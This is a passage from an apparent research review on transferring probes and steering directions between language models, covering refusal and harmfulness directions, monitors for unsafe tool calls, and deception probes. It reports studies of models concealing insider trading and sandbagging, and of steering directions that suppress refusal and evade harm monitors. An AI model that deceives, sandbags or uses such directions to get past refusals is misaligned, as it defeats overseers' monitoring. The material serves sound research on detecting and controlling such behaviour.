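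None of these studies set a cut-off on one group of language pairs and then tested it on another, as a stopping rule would require. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results is easy. In Søgaard and colleagues' data, an eigenvector score of 4.5 separates every failed pair from every successful one. But in Patra and colleagues' version of the measure, the same cut-off would have rejected English–Spanish, which scored 5.9 and reached 81.7% accuracy. Even in the original data, it would have rejected Greek, although identically spelled words were enough to find a useful map for it.

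Li and colleagues came closer to a stopping rule by studying the rough dictionary that Artetxe and colleagues' method builds at the start. They measured the average cosine similarity between its translations and the correct ones. Below a threshold that varied by language pair, the method never recovered. With 200 dimensions, the English–Vietnamese dictionary scored 0.15, below its threshold of 0.17. The starting dictionaries for four pairs of similar languages scored above their thresholds, while those for distant pairs generally scored below.

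Computing this average requires the correct translations, as relational similarity does. Anyone who has them can instead fit a map on some and test it on the rest, which measures accuracy directly and doesn't require many translations. For English paired with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai, Li and colleagues needed only 74 to 154 known word pairs in the starting dictionary to reach the best accuracy they could get that way.

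## Probes and steering directions carried between model families

Running the same texts through two language models usually gives enough paired activations to fit a map between them. It is still unclear how well a probe or steering direction works after transfer through a map fitted on ordinary text unrelated to the concept it targets. In the most direct comparison so far, probes transferred better than steering directions.

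### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker used three instruction-tuned models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B), which gave six ordered pairs of source and target. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and for sentiment, 2,000 Yelp reviews. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts (6,400 full sentences and the first half of each), so the truthfulness and sentiment labels did not influence the maps.

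Pushing harder along a steering direction increases both its intended effect and its side effects, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. At those strengths, they measured how much each direction widened the gap between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

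The table compares each carried probe and mean difference with the target model's own. It gives the carried probe's above-chance AUROC and the carried mean difference's effect, each as a share of the target's value.

| Source → target | Probe, truthfulness | Probe, sentiment | Steering, truthfulness | Steering, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 89% | 64% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 86% | 44% | 72% |
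| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 91% | 54% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 91% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 91% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 91% | 69% | 81% |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the carried probe kept a larger share of its AUROC than the steering direction kept of its effect. Part of this lead comes from the ceiling on AUROC. Measured by class separation (d'), the carried probes kept 65–79%, which is still more than the steering share in nine cases, including all six for truthfulness. The comparison is still rough because d' and steering effect measure different things.

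The gap was clearer for a third concept, "unknown", which marks questions that a model can't answer correctly. The target's own probes had AUROCs of 0.92–0.94, further below the maximum of 1. Carried probes kept 82–92% of the d', but carried steering directions produced only 30–79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the target's own directions produced. This increase was counted on questions where the model would otherwise have given an uncertain wrong answer.

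Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 80% strong and one below 50% weak. By that standard, only three of the 12 truthfulness and sentiment cases had a clear result. For truthfulness, Llama to Gemma was strong for the probe and weak for steering. For sentiment, Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen were strong for both. The other nine were inconclusive because the steering share fell between the two thresholds. The cases also overlap, since each of the three models appears in two-thirds of them, so "11 of 12" does not amount to 12 separate confirmations.

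### What the wrong rule does

As a control, the researchers also swapped the rules, carrying steering directions by the probe rule and probes by the steering rule. Steering directions carried by the probe rule did worse than those carried by the steering rule in all 12 cases, with shares from −13% to 85%. Probes carried by the steering rule failed only when Gemma was the target, where they kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUROC, compared with 62–87% in Llama and Qwen. A developer who tested only on Llama and Qwen could use the wrong rule without noticing.

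Gemma's mean difference shows what each rule preserves. It is a poor detector even in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it steers Gemma well. When the researchers carried it into Llama and Qwen by the probe rule, it was still a poor detector (AUROC 0.52–0.58) and barely steered them. With the steering rule, it steered those models 62–81% as strongly as their own mean differences.

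The two rules give the same vector when the map is a Procrustes rotation. In ten cases, probes carried with this rotation kept 80–95% of the above-chance AUROC, about as much as with ridge regression. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the rotation and 86% and 91% with ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker did not test steering with the rotation.

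### Why steering directions lose more

The models may be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. But some of the steering loss could come from the maps, whose R² was much lower on the concept texts than on Wikipedia sentences. Errors at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect the probe, whereas steering adds the whole carried vector to the activations, so any wrong component can disturb the output. If the side effect is held at a fixed level, the useful component then has to be smaller.

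But R² alone doesn't explain which directions lost most. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma had the best fit on the concept texts (R² of 0.25 and 0.26) but gave the weakest steering.

The choice of direction also matters. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the mean difference steered better after the move than the carried mean difference in all six pairs. It had 79–120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference, and 63–85% of the effect of the target's own in-between direction, which was also stronger than the target's mean difference.

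One way to separate the two explanations would be to fit the maps on texts about the concept. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, for 11 concepts and three models (Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). For seven of the concepts, they measured the probability the steered model gave to the answer that shows the behaviour. The table shows results for four of these concepts, with Llama-2 as the target.

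| Behaviour | No steering | Llama-2's own direction | From Qwen2 | From Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| Accepting correction | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Survival instinct | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Sycophancy | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 70.2% |

The carried directions seem to lose nothing, but the method nearly guarantees that result. Let X hold the source's activations on the concept texts, one row per text, and let Y hold the target's. Huang and colleagues fitted a matrix T by least squares without a penalty. If there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, the fit is normally exact, so XT = Y. The source's mean difference is a weighted sum of the rows of X, which can be written cᵀX, with positive weights for texts that show the behaviour and negative weights for the others. Carrying it gives

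cᵀXT = cᵀY

which is the target's own mean difference. The map has simply looked up the answer, and the near-identical scores for survival instinct are what one would expect from that.

Huang and colleagues also fit the map on one concept's texts and used it to carry the direction for a different concept. They report that this works, and that directions from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters can steer one with 7 billion. These findings are better evidence that the models share a structure than the scores in the table are.

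### Steering a large model from a smaller sibling

Several groups have moved directions between models of one family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Moving a direction within a family still requires a map. Even McCann's copies of Pythia-70m, which differed only in random seed, were related by rotations that looked random.

Chen and colleagues used OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, to fit maps between the activations of pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models. To test a map, they ran the first half of one model, mapped its activations into the other model and let that model finish the computation. Mapping from the smaller model into the larger one raised the larger model's prediction error by 11–39%. The combined model was never better than the smaller model alone, so the map didn't give access to the larger model's full ability.

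Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m did about as well on Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. Probes that used only a few sparse-autoencoder features were less reliable, and those for code and for languages worked poorly until the researchers retrained them.

The steering direction for each of 20 European languages was the average activation on text in that language minus the average on English text. Steering was tested by giving the models English prompts and counting how often the steered reply was in the intended language.

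| Language | Gemma-2-2B, own direction | Gemma-2-2B, carried from 9B | Gemma-2-9B, own direction | Gemma-2-9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

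Transfer generally worked better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText. The map may have had too few examples of the rarer languages to learn from. But the models probably also saw less of those languages in training and may represent them less similarly, and fitting the map on better-chosen text wouldn't fix that.

The French row shows a problem with using the target model's own direction as the standard. The larger model, which was the target, almost never responded to its own direction, while the carried one succeeded 69% of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed the same pattern. A ratio of the two success rates would exaggerate how well the carried directions worked, because the baseline had failed.

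The text used to fit the map may also explain why directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. Chen and colleagues computed these directions at the end of the prompt, after special tokens that mark conversation turns. OpenWebText contains no such tokens, so the map was never fitted to them. They offer this explanation as a conjecture. Another possible reason is that some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples.

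In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) moved steering directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B with a map fitted on ten million tokens of general text. They asked the larger model multiple-choice questions on 13 topics, including narcissism and openness, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. Its preferences under the carried direction correlated with those under its own direction at 0.73–0.98, depending on the topic.

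That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model answered the same questions both times and its preferences would correlate even if neither direction did anything. With no steering, the correlation would be exactly 1. Their formula also adds the map's offset to each carried direction, although it should cancel. A test on refusal, where they judged the model's actual replies, is more persuasive.

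Bello and colleagues also argue that the two models' features are linearly related. They took 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from each model and fitted a linear map that predicts the smaller model's features from the larger model's. The total error was about 114. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the smaller model's features have a combined length of √16,384 = 128. The larger model's feature vectors have 3,584 entries each, and a regression with that many inputs would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584) = 113 even if the two sets were unrelated. The random matrices used for comparison gave much larger errors, but probably only because their vectors were longer.

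### A map fitted without any text

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tried a shortcut that needs no activations for fitting. A model has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation gives the token's score as the next token. For each model, they computed the cosines between the unembedding vectors of 20,000 tokens. These cosines correlated strongly between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not within Gemma 2.

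They then fitted a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens and used it to carry steering directions from the inner layers of one model to the other. This let them steer Llama-3-8B with directions from its 1- and 3-billion-parameter siblings. The method assumes that inner layers use much the same coordinates as the output, which is plausible because each layer only adds an update to the running sum.

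Murphy and Brostow tested how well this shortcut works across families, using their steering directions for single words. They used 17 models from five families, forming 56 ordered pairs of similarly sized models. The table gives the rank correlation between the effects of a carried direction and the effects of the target model's own direction.

| Depth in the model | Linear map fitted on unembeddings | Rotation fitted at that layer | Ridge regression fitted at that layer |
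|---|---|---|---|
| 20–33% | 0.44–0.48 | 0.85–0.86 | – |
| 53% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The shortcut loses little of the correlation near the output but about half of it in the early layers, so a developer whose probe reads an early layer should fit the map on that layer. The shortcut may also work better for single words than for broad concepts such as truthfulness, since every word has its own unembedding vector.

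These correlations compare the pattern of a direction's effects and ignore their size. Murphy and Brostow also measured the size of some effects. Between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, rotated directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own, although they pushed the right way in every pair. The loss was far smaller in Qwen3-VL, which was trained on both images and text. A rotated direction for "elephant" minus "dog" could make the model call a photographed dog an elephant. Across all the tested swaps, rotated directions worked 87% of the time, compared with 99% for the model's own.

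### Which layer corresponds to which

Each of these maps connects a layer in one model to a layer in the other, but the researchers chose the layers differently. For the same two Gemma 2 models, Chen and colleagues matched layer 20 of the smaller with layer 33 of the larger, while Bello and colleagues used layer 20 in both. The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger has 42, so Bello and colleagues paired a layer three-quarters of the way through the smaller model with one just before the middle of the larger.

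The simplest method is to match layers at the same relative depth, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Another is to count back from the output. Chen and colleagues instead compared the layers' activations on a small sample of text. They dropped the directions in which each layer varied little, found pairs of directions, one from each layer, that correlated as strongly as possible, and averaged those correlations. They then chose the layer with the highest average.

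A poor layer match probably harms steering more than probing. Within single models, Sadeghi and Becker found that probe accuracy changed little from three-eighths of the way through the model onwards, while steering for truthfulness depended far more on the layer. Steering Llama along the mean-difference direction shifted the answer gap by 0.31 at layer 14 but only 0.03 at layer 28, even though they allowed nearly five times the side effect there. They did not repeat this sweep with directions carried from another model.

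A layer may also have no single counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, developed a method called MATCHA that learns which layers to combine. Suppose that model A has a probe and a developer wants to use it on model B. MATCHA rebuilds each of A's layers from a weighted average of all of B's layers. The weight of B's layer j in rebuilding A's layer i is

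αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here qᵢ is a learned vector for A's layer i, kⱼ is a linear function of B's activation at layer j, and d is the number of entries in each. The weights for each of A's layers add up to 1, and they change with the prompt because kⱼ does. A linear map shared by all layers, followed by a small neural network, then converts the average into A's coordinates.

The researchers fitted MATCHA on about 1,000 conversations for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The learned weights mostly linked layers at similar relative depths, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Keeping only the layer with the largest weight made it harder to match a converted activation with the right prompt. Using the same weights for every prompt also did worse.

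To test probes, they used a linear classifier that detects wrong answers to trivia questions. The table gives AUROC.

| Where the probe came from | Separate linear maps, same relative depth | MATCHA's conversion, same relative depth | Full MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of similar size | 0.589 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| A smaller model | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| A larger model | 0.601 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

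The first two columns match layers the same way, so the difference between them comes from how the methods convert activations. Learning which layers to combine added another 0.03–0.04 in two rows but almost nothing for probes from smaller models.

Each linear map in the first column had only about 1,000 examples to learn from, compared with 12,800 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, so the low scores in that column don't show that linear maps are inadequate. MATCHA gets many examples from each conversation because it shares one conversion among all layers.

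Even the best scores are modest for a monitor. Some of the shortfall may come from the task, because models get different questions wrong.

For steering, Sudakov and colleagues tested only directions that suppress refusal. MATCHA beat the other methods on all three sets of harmful requests. It is also fast, at about 0.06 milliseconds per conversion. But its weights depend on the prompt and its conversion isn't linear, so a developer can't reduce a carried probe to one fixed list of weights for the target. The monitor has to collect activations from every layer of the target and convert them each time it runs.

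## Refusal and harmfulness directions across models

A text's harmfulness is a different property from a model's refusal, since a model may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one because it contains an alarming word. Most experiments on transferring safety directions between models have studied refusal, but researchers usually find a refusal direction using prompts that also differ in harmfulness.

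### Recognising harm and refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed, for each of several chat models, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. This direction is called the "refusal direction" because adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions. But a well-trained chat model refuses nearly every harmful instruction and answers the harmless ones, so the mean difference mixes signs of harm with signs of an upcoming refusal.

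Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two can be told apart by position. Harmfulness is readable at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last token before the reply, after the chat format's fixed markers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this in 15 models, using prompts on which two models disagreed. Take the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let π_A be the AUROC of A's score at picking out the prompts that A refused, and π_B the same for B. Their statistic is

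Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both scores measure only how harmful the text is, they rank the prompts the same way, and a ranking that puts A's refusals near the top puts B's near the bottom. If the AUROC for A is 0.7, the AUROC for B is then 0.3, and Π is 0. If each score tracks whether its own model refuses, both AUROCs exceed 0.5 and Π is positive. Scores from the end of the request were largely shared across models, while scores from just before the reply tracked each model's own decision to refuse or comply. Anyone who carries a probe that reads the position just before the reply to another model therefore has to test it against that model's own refusals.

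The refusal and harmfulness directions can also be far apart within one model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. Refusal depended on harm in two of the four models the paper examined and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A refusal direction from one model may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

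A single model can also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. Steering with any of them still led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal.

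### Carrying a refusal direction

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used linear maps and autoencoders to transfer steering directions between models of up to 3 billion parameters. The directions were for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) point out that these maps were fitted on each task's own data, which leaves open how much a map fitted on ordinary text would transfer.

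They varied the fitting texts for 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, carried it into the other models with ridge regression, and counted how many harmless prompts each target model refused when steered with it. The table gives the increase in refusals as a share of the increase that the target's own direction produces, averaged over 100 source-target pairs.

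| Texts used to fit the map | Share of the target's own effect |
|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |
| The same, plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% |
| School maths problems only | 2% |
| No map: a random direction in the target | 1% |

The 54% figure is the relevant one for a developer who has no harmful prompts to run through the target model. It is uncertain (95% interval 37% to 70%), but it falls within the 44–69% range that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness with maps fitted on Wikipedia.

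The 102% result has limited practical use because anyone with harmful and harmless prompts sorted into two groups can run them through the target and compute its refusal direction directly, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The carried direction also seems to depend little on whether the source model refuses anything. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, yet with the 32 extra prompts, at least 35 of the 50 runs that used it as the source must have recovered at least 80% of the target's effect, since 97% of all 500 runs did. The map probably carries the contrast between harmful and harmless text, which leads the target to refuse.

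The random control matters because steering in almost any direction can disturb a model. Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed (2026), who carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much.

### Fewer unsafe tool calls in larger siblings

Chat models can refuse in words and still make the harmful tool call, such as one that filters out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. Bonás and colleagues therefore measured tool calls. Every scenario contained a harmful request, so their direction reflects differences in what the model did, with the harmfulness of the request roughly constant. They sampled four responses to each request and computed the share with an unsafe call. They then computed the direction as a weighted average of the activations, with positive weights for requests with an above-average share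 and negative weights for the rest.

They carried this direction from three smaller models into larger models in the same families, using the compressed maps described earlier, fitted only on harmless texts. Subtracting the direction cut the share of responses with an unsafe call by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B (from 18.6% to 10.9%) and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B (from 48.4% to 13.0%). On 914 legitimate tool-use tasks, accuracy fell by 0.8 points in Ministral and not at all in Llama. The 800 responses per condition came from only 40 scenarios, so the 95% intervals for the reductions in unsafe calls are wide (2–13 points for Ministral and 23–47 for Llama).

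The researchers found no usable steering strength for the third target, Qwen3.5-27B. They chose strengths by how much each reduced tool calls in a development set, and Qwen made none of the relevant calls there in 340 responses, so the result doesn't show whether the direction would have worked.

They also tried other directions at the same layer and strength. The table gives the change in unsafe calls, in percentage points.

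| Direction | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Carried from the smaller model | −7.7 | −35.2 |
| Target's own | −10.5 | −29.9 |
| Makes any tool call, safe or unsafe | −10.3 | −28.4 |
| Weights of a probe for unsafe calls | −3.1 | −14.8 |
| Shuffled labels | +6.8 | −17.6 |
| Three random directions | at most 1.6 either way | at most 1.6 either way |

The carried direction did about as well as the target model's own, but what it represents is unclear. A direction for making any tool call (third row) had nearly the same effect, and its cosine with the direction for unsafe calls was above 0.99 in the three source models. The intervention may mainly make the model less likely to call tools when a request is harmful. Legitimate tool use barely changed, so the intervention can't simply be suppressing all tool calls.

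In Llama, the direction from shuffled labels achieved half the reduction, even though shuffling should have removed any link to unsafe behaviour. In a companion test of the opposite effect, it moved Llama's rate by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the carried direction. A direction from shuffled labels is still a weighted sum of real activations, so it probably lies along axes where the model's activations vary a lot. A random direction mostly doesn't, so it is too weak a control.

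The size of the effect also depends on which model judges the calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed on 59% of the 952 Llama responses that contained a candidate call, and no human checked the labels. Unsafe responses fell by 38.6 percentage points by Claude's labels and 12.4 by Grok's. The proportional reductions were much closer, at 72% and 68%, because Claude labelled far more calls unsafe to begin with.

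### From a language model to image generators

An image generator uses a text encoder to turn a prompt into activations, then draws an image from them. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) carried a safety direction from a language model into that encoder. They computed the direction as the mean difference in activations between 1,000 safe prompts and unsafe versions of the same scenes, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse there. They fitted the maps between models on harmless captions and encyclopedia text, and scaled every carried direction to a comparable length.

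The table shows the share of 4,703 risky prompts that produced an image flagged by either of two automatic detectors, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. The numbers in brackets are FID scores, which measure how much images for harmless captions differ from a set of reference images, so lower is better.

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
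| None | 30.7% (29) | 28.6% (35) | 38.4% (32) | 30.4% (32) |
| Generator's own | 8.5% (35) | 9.6% (44) | 16.3% (35) | 9.1% (42) |
| Carried, ridge regression | 11.0% (36) | 12.4% (42) | 17.1% (34) | 10.5% (42) |
| Carried, Procrustes | 3.8% (34) | 3.5% (49) | 8.7% (43) | 0.2% (74) |
| Random | 28.1% (32) | 29.9% (37) | 22.2% (42) | 17.1% (46) |

With ridge regression, the carried direction came within four points of the generator's own, with about the same loss of image quality. The Procrustes map produced far fewer unsafe images, but it more than doubled the FID score on Z-Image-Turbo. Part of that reduction in unsafe images may come from degrading the images, since a random direction also made them worse on that model and cut unsafe output by 13 points. On Flux1-Schnell, where a random direction had little effect, the Procrustes map reduced unsafe output more than the generator's own direction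 did, with no further loss of image quality.

Moving from text to images is also a smaller step than it sounds, because the direction acts on the text encoder, which in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo is itself a Qwen language model. The experiment therefore shows that the direction transfers between two models that process text and then affects the resulting images.

### Refusal in other languages

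A direction may also carry over from one language to another within the same model, which requires no map. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions were similar across languages in which models reliably refuse harmful requests, but harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated in English.

Ivanova (2026) tested three more languages with little training text in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5-14B and machine-translated prompts. Adding the English refusal direction lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. At layer 30, where the English direction works best, Bashkir's own direction was almost at right angles to it (cosine −0.01). Harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts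 barely formed separate groups at that layer, so the difference between their means may have contained little signal. The English and Bashkir directions were most similar at layers 35–40.

Harm detection may carry across languages better than refusal does. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model whose middle layers detected harm in much the same way in every language tested. The activation change that accompanied refusal came later and had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction.

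### What the words alone can predict

A harmfulness probe needs a different control from a steering direction. Suppose a probe has learned to respond to words such as "kill" and "bomb". Every language model encodes those words, so the probe would transfer to any of them and score well wherever harmful prompts contain more such words than harmless ones. Its transfer would not be evidence that the models share a representation of harm. To rule this out, a researcher can train a classifier that uses only the prompt's text and compare it with the probe on the same test.

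In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes classified over 98% of prompts correctly when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 84–100%, and usually above 95%. On two unseen sets of harmful prompts, the probes caught only 0–43%. These sets contained no harmless prompts, so the low scores could mean either that the probes ranked prompts badly or that their thresholds were wrong for the new data.

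In a more informative test, they replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When they also paraphrased the prompts to change their form, the probes classified 83–100% correctly. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request, probably because the harmless training prompts were phrased differently.

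Better training prompts can remove that shortcut. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He tested each probe on question types it hadn't seen, then on harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful from OR-Bench. The last column gives the share of those harmless prompts that the probe flagged at its default threshold.

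| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe clearly detected more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe's lead over vocabulary alone was only 0.03, within the margin of error, while the largest model's probe kept a lead of 0.20. The same probes worked about as well on models fine-tuned from these four, but for Llama this is little evidence that the probe detects harm in the fine-tuned models, because much of what carried over could be vocabulary.

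Mishra and colleagues found a similar limit with reworded prompts. At the end of the request, where scores are shared across models, ordinary probes did no better than classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings. Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' monitor for this position, ranked harm less accurately than a word-frequency classifier in all 15 models. Scores from just before the reply caught more harmful prompts, flagging 44% compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But that gain tracked the model's decision to refuse, so such a probe is least useful on requests that a model would readily answer.

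If a text-only classifier performs as well as a carried harmfulness probe, a developer can run the classifier on any model's prompts without a map. The most informative test of a carried refusal probe uses prompts that only one of the two models refuses, because the probe can't then succeed by tracking the wording or the source model's behaviour instead of the target's decision.

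## Deception and truthfulness probes across models

Anyone can tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but whether a model is lying depends on what that model knows. Researchers have trained "truth" and "deception" probes on several properties, and only some of these properties have labels that carry over from one model to another.

### What a deception probe might detect

| Target | Example | What settles the label |
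|---|---|---|
| False statement in a text | "The city of Paris is in Australia" | The facts |
| Mistaken answer | The model gives the wrong capital | The facts and the model's answer |
| Instructed lying | The model answers falsely because its prompt tells it to | The prompt and the model's answer |
| Strategic deception | The model hides an illegal trade from its manager | What the model knew and what it was trying to achieve |

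Like several other works, *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates deception in pursuit of a goal from misleading output that merely results from training. It counts both as deception, but a monitor for scheming needs to find only the first.

A probe can easily learn the wrong target, because the property it is meant to detect often coincides with another in the training data. If a model always obeys an instruction to lie, a false answer is also the answer the instruction called for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained only on such examples cannot distinguish whether an answer is false from whether it follows the instruction, and that testing the probe on more examples of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

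Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes track falsehood or broken expectations. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction, and labeled the true statements as lies. A probe for falsehood should rank these examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while a probe for broken expectations should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither property reliably.

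### The reference deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained linear probes on activations from layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B while the model was under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on scenarios that gave the model a reason to mislead someone, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

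A probe trained on instructed lies can still be less accurate on spontaneous ones in a model of this size. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous deception ranked instructed deception almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). When tested on spontaneous deception, the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous deception. Class separation (d') was about 2.0 for the former and 2.9 for the latter.

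The loss was larger when the classifier also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed lies, which are easier to collect because the prompt supplies the label, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. After training on spontaneous deception, those figures were 92.5% and 77%.

### Probes that fail on another dataset

Smaller models give much worse results. In five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on Apollo's roleplaying, insider-trading or sandbagging dialogues averaged 0.88–0.91 on held-out dialogues from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, they averaged 0.468. In all five models, probes trained on roleplaying usually scored the honest sandbagging dialogues as more deceptive than the deceptive ones (0.157–0.273). The 70B model had written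 all the dialogues, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies.

The figures depend on how the probe is built. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on roleplaying and tested it on sandbagging, using Llama-3.1-8B, and got 0.606 where the five-model test had 0.157. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference, since they used layer 15 of 32 and the lower figure comes from around layer 9. Early layers seem to reflect a sentence's form more than its truth. In the same model, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards at layers 4–10, but correctly in the middle layers.

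Yoo and Skapars also showed that a better probe was possible. They projected the activations onto the top 100 principal components of the roleplaying data and trained probes on selected components. The table gives AUROC on each test dataset.

| Test dataset | Trained on roleplaying, full activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels | Trained on the test dataset |
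|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | – | – | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

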